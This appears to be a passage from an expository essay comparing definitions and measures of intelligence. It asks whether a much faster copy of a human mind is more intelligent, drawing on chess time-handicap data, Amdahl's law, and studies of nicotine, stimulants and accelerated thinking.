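Restricting the choice to simple machines is still reasonable. One can then rank one agent above another if it scores higher under every simple machine. A program that learns from experience would probably outscore one that ignores it under any of them. The repeater and the switcher would remain unranked, as they should, because there is no good reason to think that sameness is simpler than difference. This method gives only a partial order, whereas the formula seemed to provide a single scale.

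Simplicity may also be the wrong basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is useful for an agent that has to guess what kind of world it is in, but it is less clear why it should determine which worlds matter when we judge the agent, especially if we already know a lot about the worlds that people, crows or machines face.

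### Efficiency in learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the goal of a single absolute scale and argues that people should measure intelligence over tasks that matter to humans. He also separates intelligence from skill. If an engineer writes a program that solves one type of IQ question, the intelligence is in the engineer's thinking, and the program is only its product. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

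value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Value is how much we care about the task. Generalization difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system cannot take from its training or its built-in knowledge. Priors are the share of the solution it had at the start, and experience is the amount of new, relevant information it received while learning.

For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9, the first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A chess program that contains its whole solution from the start has a generalization difficulty of about zero, so it scores almost nothing for chess, even if it beats everyone.

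The scale depends on which tasks count, how valuable each one is, and what level of skill is good enough. Chollet accepts this and calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He also defines difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so they depend somewhat on the reference machine. The choice of machine matters less than in Legg and Hutter's measure, because he divides these lengths by the length of the whole solution. If the solution is long, a few extra bits hardly change the result.

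Chollet thinks a fair comparison requires two systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level and start with similar knowledge. He considers the one that needs less experience more intelligent. This requirement rules out many comparisons people want to make, such as between a crow and an octopus. His approach also conflicts with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is based on performance. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine that outperformed everyone in virtually all domains would be superintelligent even if it first had to read far more than a person could in many lifetimes. Chollet's definition could rate that machine below an ordinary person.

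Efficient learning is clearly part of what people mean by intelligence, but it may not be all of it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Efficient learning is also hard to measure. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to measure it, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses interactive environments. It counts how many actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that number with a human baseline.

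### Capability and generality

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes the work of the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo as the most comprehensive effort to evaluate very different kinds of minds. He and his colleagues split general intelligence into two quantities, capability and generality. Unlike the g factor, both can be measured without comparing members of a population. Adding a thousand copies of an unusual program to a group can change the g factor, but it doesn't change the other members' capability or generality if task difficulty is set independently of the group.

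They begin by giving each task a difficulty and plotting how often an agent succeeds at each level. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is high if the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. To calculate it, they first find the spread of the curve,

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of successes − capability)),

and generality is 1 divided by the spread.

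Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to 5 and none above, while another solves half of the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5. The first agent's successes have an average difficulty of 2.5, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. The second's successes have an average difficulty of 5, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. The first agent is less likely to fail at an easy task.

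The researchers applied this to 48 people and 12 computer programs that continued series of letters, such as a, d, g, j. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some hard series built on such steps but failed at easy ones that followed a different pattern.

This scale depends on how one measures difficulty. In another test, 419 programs sorted 150 iris flowers into species. A neural network had the highest capability when the researchers based a flower's difficulty on how many similar flowers belonged to other species, but a different type of program came first when they based it on how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. Even with an agreed measure of difficulty, one agent can be more capable but less general than another, so capability and generality together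 do not rank every pair.

### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes measuring how small a target an agent can hit among the possible outcomes. We rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. An agent that gets the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has exerted ten bits, and one whose outcome just makes the top quarter has exerted two.

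This depends on knowing what the agent wants and on how one counts outcomes. Opening a lock with 1,000 combinations takes about ten bits if each combination is an outcome, but one bit if the only outcomes are "open" and "shut" and they count equally.

Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised two good objections. One was that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so somebody who tries all 1,000 combinations gets the same ten bits as a safecracker who listens to the lock and opens it at once. The other was that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He thinks that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

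Patel's objection works against the informal definition but not against Legg and Hutter's formula. In the formula, every agent starts each environment in the same position with the same actions available, so a dictator has no advantage over a clerk.

Yudkowsky answers that intelligence is *efficient* optimization across many domains, so one should divide optimization power by the resources used. The safecracker then scores higher than the person who tries every combination. But minds use time, energy, money and other people's help, so someone still has to decide how to weight these resources against each other.

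### Newer formal proposals

Researchers are still proposing new definitions, several of which do not use rewards. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) bases intelligence on indistinguishability (roughly, how hard it is to tell a system's own examples of a concept from genuine ones). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares six definitions and concludes that one based on predictive ability is best for comparing humans with AI. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes "intelligence density", which depends on how many different, correct and independent responses a system can give and does not require anyone to specify goals.

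A general comparison of two minds that leaves out goals still requires choosing which concepts they should imitate, which events they should predict, or which situations they should respond to. The last proposal also uses the lengths of shortest programs to judge whether responses are independent, so it again requires a reference machine.

### Computation and time

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses. An agent that works out its moves by clever thinking would get the same score as one that looks up the same moves in an impossibly large table. Leike and Hutter show that a program could score almost as high as AIXI by storing AIXI's moves for a long enough initial period and then doing anything at all.

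Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their measure because they think it would be a mistake to make limits on computing resources part of the definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not treat its smaller brain as a reason to call it more intelligent. They still consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, and their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn from few observations.

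The measure also counts turns instead of seconds. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century to choose a move scores the same as one that makes the same move in a millisecond. Real environments rarely wait, which one could model by giving each turn a time limit and treating a late answer as no action. The slow agent could then score much lower than the fast one, so whether the two are equally intelligent would depend on how long a turn lasts.

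## A person and a faster copy of that person

Legg and Hutter's measure gives two minds the same score if they always make the same choices, however long each of them takes. To test whether that is right, suppose someone makes an exact working copy of a person's mind on a computer (a whole brain emulation) and runs it 10,000 times faster than the original. Every process speeds up by the same factor and nothing else changes, so the copy has the person's memories, talents and blind spots. It lives through a year of its own time in about 53 minutes, or 32 seconds at a million times the original speed.

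Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's description of such a mind. At 10,000 times human speed it would need only seconds to read a book, and it could finish a doctoral thesis between lunch and dinner. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the slower of these two minds would watch it sink toward the carpet for several hours. (Bostrom exaggerates slightly. A cup that falls one meter lands in 0.45 seconds, which is 75 minutes to a mind 10,000 times faster than ours.)

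The factor of 10,000 has some basis in physics. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. They allow a thousand sequential transistor steps for each firing of a neuron, which leaves a factor of 10,000. They are estimating how fast human-style thinking could run in principle, not predicting how fast anyone could run a detailed copy of a brain.

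Comparing a crow with an octopus requires deciding how much each ability counts, because each animal is better at some things. The copy and the original have the same strengths and weaknesses, so changing how much each ability counts can't favor either one unless speed itself counts.

### Whether speed counts

Chalmers assumes that speed alone doesn't add intelligence, so he would call the copy faster but no more intelligent. He treats growth in speed and growth in intelligence as logically independent, though he thinks they would work well together. Suppose each machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first design takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months, so ten generations fit into just under four years. The last machine is 1,024 times as fast as the first designer and about 2.6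 times as intelligent, if such a ratio is meaningful. Without the gains in speed, the same ten steps would take twenty years and end at the same level of intelligence.

Other definitions require speed. According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), a superintelligence by definition outperforms humans in every intellectual activity, including bullet chess, in which each player has a minute or two for the whole game. A machine wiser than anyone alive would not qualify if it needed a week for each move.

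In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists speed as one of three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "vastly qualitatively smarter" than a human mind and at least as fast.

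*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning that they are especially good at different tasks. A collective suits work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. But Bostrom thinks the three have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. The fast copy, for instance, might study brains for a thousand years of its own time and then improve its own design.

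Ranking minds by indirect reach gives some of them too much credit. People today may have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, since they may be able to build one, but that doesn't make them as intelligent. Indirect reach also depends on starting with a mind that is good enough to make the first improvements.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" at very high speed would produce any human insight. He doubts it, although he allows that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. He calls a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weakly superhuman" and thinks "strong superhumanity" would be something more. Bostrom (1998) made much the same distinction when Doug Bailey asked him whether a superintelligence would reach more milestones than people could, or would only reach them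 sooner.

Weak superhumanity could still be formidable. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. He writes that over years, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would incidentally set him free. Five years of planning for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the guards.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh borrows the dog example and argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He concludes that speed alone does not increase intelligence. The example does show that faster thinking cannot always substitute for better thinking. But it is weaker evidence about people, who can learn to read in a year and to practice medicine in ten, whereas a dog given ten extra years would mostly keep doing what dogs already do.

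In *Genius dogs*, a playful message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) described a way to get genius out of dogs. Trainers teach twenty poodles to respond to colored lights by pushing with a paw, so that each push carries out one elementary step of a computation. They then copy the dogs' brains onto an enormous computer and run the copies at great speed. When a bored dog makes a mistake, the other nineteen outvote it. Together the dogs can run any program, including a simulation of a human genius.

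In *Re: Genius dogs*, Yudkowsky (1997) replied that the program would be superintelligent and the dogs would not. This must be right if we want to compare minds at all, since otherwise a computer chip would be as intelligent as the best program it could run. The speeds in the thought experiment would also be far too low to run such a program. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^15 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need 32 million years to simulate one second of a brain's activity. A copy running a million times faster would still need 32 years.

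### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Walsh adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience, and doubts that a faster clock could replace them. The answer depends partly on whether the copy's surroundings speed up too, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. Hutter considers three cases. The figures below are invented and assume that a person normally has ten thoughts for each new observation.

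| | Thoughts per second | Observations per second | Thoughts per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Mind and world ten times faster | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the mind ten times faster | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Only the world ten times faster | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If the copy lives in a simulated town that is sped up by the same factor, it cannot notice any difference. It has the same thoughts in the same order and gains experience at the usual rate by its own clock. If it can look out at the real world, it sees people who are slower but, as Hutter remarks, not dumber. An outside observer sees everything in the town happen faster.

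If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it can think longer about each observation. Hutter calls such reflection a key aspect of intelligence and expects it to improve decisions. But the mind also receives fewer observations relative to how much it thinks, and he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a few observations, however long they think.

Speeding up only the world has the opposite effect, giving each decision more information but less thought. Hutter compares this to working with very slow colleagues. If they replied faster, you would get more done, even though this would feel the same as becoming slower yourself. The benefit has a limit too, because a mind can use only so much information at a time.

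Speeding up a mind can therefore look like a gain or a mixed blessing, depending on whether time is measured outside the mind or as the mind experiences it. A faster mind makes more intelligent decisions per hour of outside time, but per hour of its own time its decisions are better reasoned and less informed, because the world changes more slowly relative to it.

Hutter then asks about two programs that always give the same answers, one of them faster. If faster hardware doesn't make a program more intelligent, it seems a faster method of reaching the same answers shouldn't either. But suppose one student adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another notices that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101. Both get 5,050, though most people would say the second student showed more intelligence. The difference in method would affect their answers only if the teacher set a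 time limit or a much longer sum.

Many programs give better answers when they have more computing time. A chess program that searches longer will often choose a better move, so a faster computer can change which move it chooses as well as how soon it chooses. Other programs stop improving after a certain amount of computing, especially on learning problems. At tic-tac-toe the best strategy is easy to find, and two players who both follow it can differ only in speed. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

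He doesn't conclude that they are the same, writing that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. He also raises a possibility that suggests a rough test. If human intelligence were already close to the highest possible level, people could understand a very fast society by recording it and playing the recording in slow motion. This should work with the copy, since its recorded thoughts are ordinary human thoughts. An hour of them would take more than a year to replay at normal human speed, but a patient friend of the original could follow them. Slowing down the thoughts of a quality superintelligence might not make them any easier to understand.

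### What extra time can buy

The relation between the copy and the original can be put exactly. Let *P*(*t*) stand for how well the original does at a task after thinking for a time *t*. A copy that runs *s* times faster then performs at the level

*P*(*s* × *t*)

after the same time on an outside clock, as long as the task needs nothing from the outside world. The copy's whole advantage is what the original would gain from having more time. On a vocabulary test it gains almost nothing, because people either know a word or don't. On a difficult proof it may gain a great deal.

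Extra time helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle has a 10 percent chance of success, whatever happened before. Ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have a chance of more than 99.99 percent. If each attempt takes the original a day and has a one in a million chance of success, the original would need about 2,700 years on average, while a copy running 10,000 times faster would need about 100 days. Extra speed doesn't help if the chance is zero, as it presumably is for a dog trying to prove a theorem.

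Checking for mistakes works similarly. If each reading of a manuscript catches half the remaining errors, ten readings reduce a thousand errors to about one. But if the writer doesn't recognize something as a mistake, the copy doesn't either, and the mistake will survive any number of readings.

The copy can also use its time to learn. At 10,000 times human speed, it can fit 10,000 hours of practice into one hour of outside time, and more than 800 years of study into a month. Its advantage would then come partly from knowledge and skill that its speed let it acquire, making it much more than a faster version of the original person. Nobody knows whether a human mind could keep learning for so long, or how much it would remember. Vinge expects a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would be about 57,000 years.

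Some limits do not depend on time. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, and a faster brain of the same design would have the same limit. Notes help, but a person who has to consult them one at a time may never notice a pattern that a mind with a larger working memory would see immediately. More time might help a person develop new concepts, since humans eventually came up with calculus and the theory of evolution. But there may be ideas that no human could reach or understand in any amount of time.

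Speed can even be a disadvantage. If a friend takes five seconds to ask a question, that feels like almost 14 hours to a copy running 10,000 times faster. Few people could keep up a pleasant conversation under these conditions. The copy is at least as good as the original at everything only if it can slow down or pause at will. *Superintelligence 5* mentions two partial remedies, making the fast mind very small or having it live in a virtual world.

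### Thinking time in chess

Chess provides a way to measure how much extra thinking time helps. Giving a player twice as much time on the clock is nearly equivalent to making them think twice as fast, and Elo ratings convert game results into points on an interval scale.

Tournament players on the chess website Lichess can choose to halve their own time before a game. *Fair time handicaps* analyzes tens of thousands of games in which the stronger player did this. Players rated between 1500 and 2300 performed about 155 points worse than usual in five-minute games, 168 points worse in three-minute games and 293 points worse in one-minute games. Under the Elo model, a player who is normally equal to an opponent would score about 29 percent with a 155-point deficit and about 16 percent with a 293-point deficit. Part of the loss in the fastest games may come from the time needed to move the pieces.

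Extra time also helps some people more than others. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) studied three-minute chess games and found that having more time left on the clock reduced blunders proportionally more among higher-rated players. It also found that players blundered more often on moves they thought about for longer. People spend longer on a move when they don't know what to do, so this doesn't mean that thinking is harmful.

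Stronger chess programs gain less from extra time. In *time odds matches*, a 2021 test, eleven programs each played copies of themselves that had twice as much time. The table shows how many rating points four of them gained from each doubling of the average time per move.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
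| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

With sixteen times as much time, the chess engine Fruit gained 471 points, while Stockfish 14 gained only 112. One reason is that chess has a ceiling. When Stockfish 14 had eight seconds per move and its copy had sixteen, 89 percent of the games were draws, which left the copy little room to show an advantage. Additional speed might keep helping for longer on tasks without such a ceiling.

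Most programs gain less from each further doubling of speed. In figures from *Doubling of time control*, a program gained 144 rating points from the first doubling and 51 from the eighth, for a total of 766 points at 256 times the original speed. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program rated 1,658 when it plays without searching ahead and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling.

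The same program also shows how well extra searching can make up for weaker judgment. The developers trained a much smaller version, which reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches. The full program reached 3,114 with only 10,000. The small version gained 176 points from its last tenfold increase in searches. Even if it kept gaining at that rate, it would need about 23 times as many searches, or about 2.3 million, to match the full program's score.

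Better judgment isn't always worth the same multiple of speed, so we can't treat the two as a single quantity by converting one into the other at a fixed rate. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a fixed rate of about 99 rating points per doubling of speed to measure progress in the chess engine Stockfish, which is a reasonable shortcut for that purpose. According to *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, version 17 beats version 14 by about 165 points in games with ten seconds per player and by almost the same margin in games with sixty seconds. At the fixed rate, version 14 would need about three times as much time to draw level in either case. It actually needs about six times as much in the short games and an estimated sixteen times as much in the longer ones.

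In announcing version 17, the Stockfish project nevertheless presents the improvement partly as a gain in speed, telling users of version 14 that they can analyze games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. The same improvement is described as faster analysis in the announcement and as better play in the match results. This supports Hutter's view that the boundary is unclear. But the gap between six and sixteen means that no single amount of "faster" is equivalent to "better".

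*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable group can, because it can work through the parts of a task one by one and loses no time to communication. Chess also provides some evidence on how speed compares with numbers. In older tests from *Useful data*, eight parallel processes gained 179 points over one process in sixty-second games, while one process given eight times as long gained 218. Groups of people may have an advantage that this test leaves out, since their members know different things and approach problems in different ways.

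Extra thinking time helps less when information is missing. In Fog of War chess, players cannot see most of their opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program called Obscuro at this game, doubling its time per move eight times, from a sixteenth of a second to sixteen seconds. After the first doubling, it scored 56.4 percent against the version with half as much time, and after the last it scored 52.3 percent. Converting all eight scores into rating points gives a total gain of about 240, compared with 766 for the same 256-fold increase in the ordinary chess figures. The two totals are only roughly comparable, because the programs and starting speeds differ and hidden pieces make luck more important. But a smaller gain is what one would expect if reasoning can only partly replace information.

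None of these results shows how well a person would play at 10,000 times normal speed. In a five-minute game, the copy would have 35 days to think, far outside the range of the Lichess figures, and it could spend some of that time studying chess.

### When the work has to wait

Outside of games, much of the work that people care about depends on things that thinking cannot hurry. Bacteria take a night to grow, concrete takes days to harden, and a trial of a drug can take years. Let *w* be the share of a job's original time that goes to waiting, and suppose that the rest runs *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

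1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

In computer science, Amdahl's law describes how the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the job is waiting and the thinking runs a thousand times faster, the whole job gets done 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times faster. For example, a project that takes nine weeks of thinking and one week of laboratory work would take one week and an hour and a half. Running the mind a million times faster would save only about another hour and a half, because the laboratory work would still take a week.

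| Share of the original time spent waiting | Mind 10 times faster | Mind 1,000 times faster | Mind 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| A thousandth | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

At a thousand times human speed, the copy experiences a week in the laboratory as more than 19 years. It spends 99 percent of its time on the project waiting, compared with a tenth for the original.

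The formula assumes that the copy does the job in the same way as the original, but a sensible copy wouldn't. It could run hundreds of projects side by side and think about one while waiting for another. It could also spend years planning each experiment so that it needed fewer, or replace some experiments with calculation. These changes reduce *w*. The table shows that reducing *w* from a tenth to a hundredth raises the limit from 10 to 100, while making the mind faster doesn't change the limit. How far *w* can fall depends on the job. A mathematician may hardly have to wait for anything, but testing whether a treatment prevents dementia twenty years later takes twenty years.

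### With and without a deadline

Whether the copy is more intelligent than the original therefore depends on the time budget. If both have an hour on the same clock, and the copy can slow down when necessary, the copy does at least as well on every task and better wherever more thought would have helped. If each has an hour of its own time, they do equally well. Chalmers and Bostrom can agree on these results and disagree only about whether to call the copy's advantage intelligence.

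A deadline on an outside clock is the natural way to compare what minds can accomplish, because competitors, diseases and the guards in Vinge's prison don't pause while a mind thinks. If the question is how good the thinking is, it is better to give each mind the same amount of its own time, just as we don't usually consider a student less able because she started an exam an hour late and handed in half as many answers.

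The choice of deadline matters even more when the two minds also differ in quality. Suppose the original needs a hundred hours to solve a routine research problem and could never solve a deep one. A genius needs ten hours for the routine problem and a thousand for the deep one. A copy of the original that runs 10,000 times faster solves the routine problem in 36 seconds but never solves the deep one. The copy dominates the genius if the deadline is an hour, but the genius dominates the copy if it is two months, because that is enough time for the genius to solve both problems. *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (2013) similarly observes that a formal measure based on an infinite lifespan would favor programs that learn slowly over programs that learn quickly. Researchers face the same choice when they set time limits for comparing people with AI agents.

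Unlike intelligence, speed has a ratio scale, so "ten thousand times faster" has a definite meaning. But running that much faster doesn't make the copy ten thousand times as intelligent. The effect of a given speed-up depends on the mind and the task. Sixteen times as much thinking time raised Fruit's chess rating by four times as many points as Stockfish 14's, and it would not help either program at tic-tac-toe.

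## Speeding up real people: test scores, quality of ideas and mood

Nobody has run a human mind at several times its normal speed. But some people react faster than others, and a drug or a reading task can slightly change the pace of one person's thinking. Psychologists have used both kinds of difference to study whether faster thinking makes people more intelligent. Their studies also suggest that faster thinking improves mood, which makes the comparison harder because mood affects decisions too.

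### Do quick people score higher?

In a typical test of mental speed, a participant watches several lamps and presses the button beside whichever one lights up. Almost nobody makes mistakes, so people differ mainly in how fast they respond. Those who respond faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed fifty years of research on this link, covering 172 studies and 53,542 participants.

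People who react faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the link is weak. A single reaction-time task usually correlates at around 0.25 with intelligence, so in a random pair of people the quicker one has the higher test score about 58 percent of the time. Speed has a similar relationship with producing ideas. Forthmann and colleagues (2018) replicated *The interrelationship between speeded and unspeeded divergent thinking and reasoning* and found a correlation of 0.21 between mental speed and how well people thought up varied ideas under time pressure.

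A correlation doesn't show that speed causes intelligence. Taller schoolchildren read better, but only because they are older. Quick reactions might help people reason, or some feature of the brain might make people both quick and good at reasoning. To separate these explanations, researchers have to speed people up and see whether their scores rise.

### Nicotine and intelligence tests

Nicotine is a convenient way to speed people up. *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1995) found that smoking a cigarette shortened people's inspection time, which is roughly how long they need to see two lines to tell which is longer. People with shorter inspection times also tend to have higher IQs, so nicotine might have raised intelligence too.

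Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested this directly by giving people nicotine through the skin. According to their conference report, *Faster equals smarter?*, 47 people each received both nicotine and a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. In one task, people held a short list in memory, then judged whether an item was on it. Nicotine made their answers faster, and the P3, a brain wave that appears as a person evaluates what they have seen, also came sooner.

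Nicotine had no statistically significant effect on intelligence test scores (p = 0.078). If nicotine did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 8 percent of the time. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the results contradict theories in which speed causes intelligence, and they suggest that brain structure may affect both.

That conclusion is too strong for such a small study. If people's results on two occasions correlate at 0.8, the published statistics imply a difference of about 2.5 IQ points between nicotine and placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.4 points in the same direction to 0.3 points in the other. On the same assumption, nicotine sped up reactions by about a fifth of the standard deviation between people. Even if the correlation of 0.25 between speed and intelligence arose entirely because speed causes intelligence,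 this increase in speed would raise IQ by slightly less than one point.

The p value would be the same whether scores rose or fell on nicotine, but the direction matters. A one-point gain fits the data easily if scores rose, but lies just outside the interval if they fell. Either way, the study rules out a gain of much more than five points, though the change in speed was so small that there was little reason to expect one.

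Nicotine also changes more than speed. A researcher at the University of Copenhagen told ScienceNordic that people on nicotine answer faster, but her own experiment indicated that their answers were worse. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*, however, reports small to moderate benefits in six of nine areas, including the accuracy of short-term memory and the speed of working memory. Because nicotine affects attention, memory and movement by different amounts, it is a poor imitation of a uniform speed-up.

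### Stimulants and hard problems

Students and office workers sometimes take stimulants as "smart drugs", hoping to think better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs on people solving the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $9, and two others weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth $7 each. The best choice is the two lighter items, worth $14 together. The obvious method, starting with the item that has the most value per kilogram, puts the $9 item in the bag and leaves no room for another. With more items, the number of possible combinations soon becomes far too large to check one by one.

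Forty adults tried eight such problems on each of four days, after taking methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. They had up to four minutes per attempt and almost never ran out of time. They found the best answer in about half of their attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change this. But the average value of the items they chose was slightly lower on the drugs.

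People worked harder for these results. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, they spent longer on each problem and moved more items in and out of the bag. Good Morning America reports that they spent about 50 percent longer on methylphenidate. On that drug, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. It is unclear whether they made each move faster. The quality of the moves fell on all three drugs, with each move adding less value on average. Bowman and colleagues found that people's first full bag was also less like the best one, and they conclude that the drugs made people more persistent but less systematic.

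The drugs also changed who did well. People with above-average gains per move on the placebo tended to be below average on methylphenidate, and vice versa, with a correlation of −0.43. Random day-to-day variation would make the two rankings less alike, but would not reverse them. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, describe a similar pattern in other research: stimulants often improve poor baseline scores but leave good ones unchanged or even lower them.

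In chess, the effect of stimulants depended on the time limit. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), the psychiatrist Andreas Franke and colleagues report giving 39 male players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo on different days. Each man played fifteen-minute games against a chess program set to his own strength. All three substances made the players think for longer, and they lost more games by running out of time. Across all 3,059 games, none of the substances improved their results.

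Players did better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo in the 2,876 games that remained after Franke and colleagues left out those lost on time. Mihailov and Savulescu put the gains at 3 to 4 percentage points. For someone who normally scores half the points, that is equivalent to 20 to 30 Elo points, much less than the roughly 155 that Lichess players lost by halving their time in five-minute games. Leaving out the games lost on time also makes the drugs look more helpful than they were, because thinking longer makes players more likely to run out of time.

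Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* quotes Franke as saying that the players seemed to reflect more deeply. Mihailov and Savulescu offer the simpler explanation that the drugs curbed the impulse to move too quickly. Coaches already teach beginners to take their time, so a grandmaster who has learned to do so might gain nothing from the drugs.

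Other trials also show that stimulants do not simply speed people up. In *Modafinil Increases the Latency of Response in the Hayling Sentence Completion Test*, modafinil made people slower at finishing sentences without making them more accurate. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, which tested the same three substances as the chess trial, found few benefits, and most were small and limited to particular tasks.

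We can therefore learn little about a faster mind from these trials. The chess players took more time on the clock, whereas a faster copy of a person would fit more thinking into the same time. The trials do show that a drug can make people put more effort into a problem without making them better at solving it.

### Racing thoughts and good moods

Stimulants affect mood as well as attention, so it is hard to tell whether a lift in mood comes from thinking faster or directly from the drug. Psychologists can avoid this problem by controlling how fast people read. In *Manic Thinking* (2006), Emily Pronin and Daniel Wegner had people read statements intended to make them feel elated or depressed. Those made to read fast felt better than those made to read slowly, even when the statements were depressing. They also felt more powerful, creative and energetic, and had a higher opinion of themselves.

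Pronin, Jacobs and Wegner followed this with six experiments on university students, reported in *Psychological Effects of Thought Acceleration* (2008). The table gives the average for the fast group first and the comparison group second. People rated how fast their thoughts felt on a scale from 1 to 9. They rated their positive mood from 1 to 5, except in the last experiment, where the spread of the answers implies a longer scale.

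| Fast group | Comparison group | People | Felt speed | Positive mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote down every idea they had | Wrote down only good ideas | 79 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 2.90 / 2.43 |
| Read out 63 ideas | Read out 7 ideas in the same time | 77 | 6.2 / 5.1 | 3.06 / 2.60 |
| Could reuse ideas they had heard | Had to think of new ideas | 66 | 4.9 / 3.9 | 2.90 / 2.58 |
| Solved easy word puzzles | Solved harder word puzzles | 26 | 5.5 / 3.3 | 3.15 / 2.51 |
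| Described a silent comedy at eight times its normal speed | Described it at normal speed | 49 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 2.43 / 1.88 |
| Read a story at twice the usual pace | Read it at half the usual pace | 33 | 6.6 / 3.9 | 4.89 / 3.39 |

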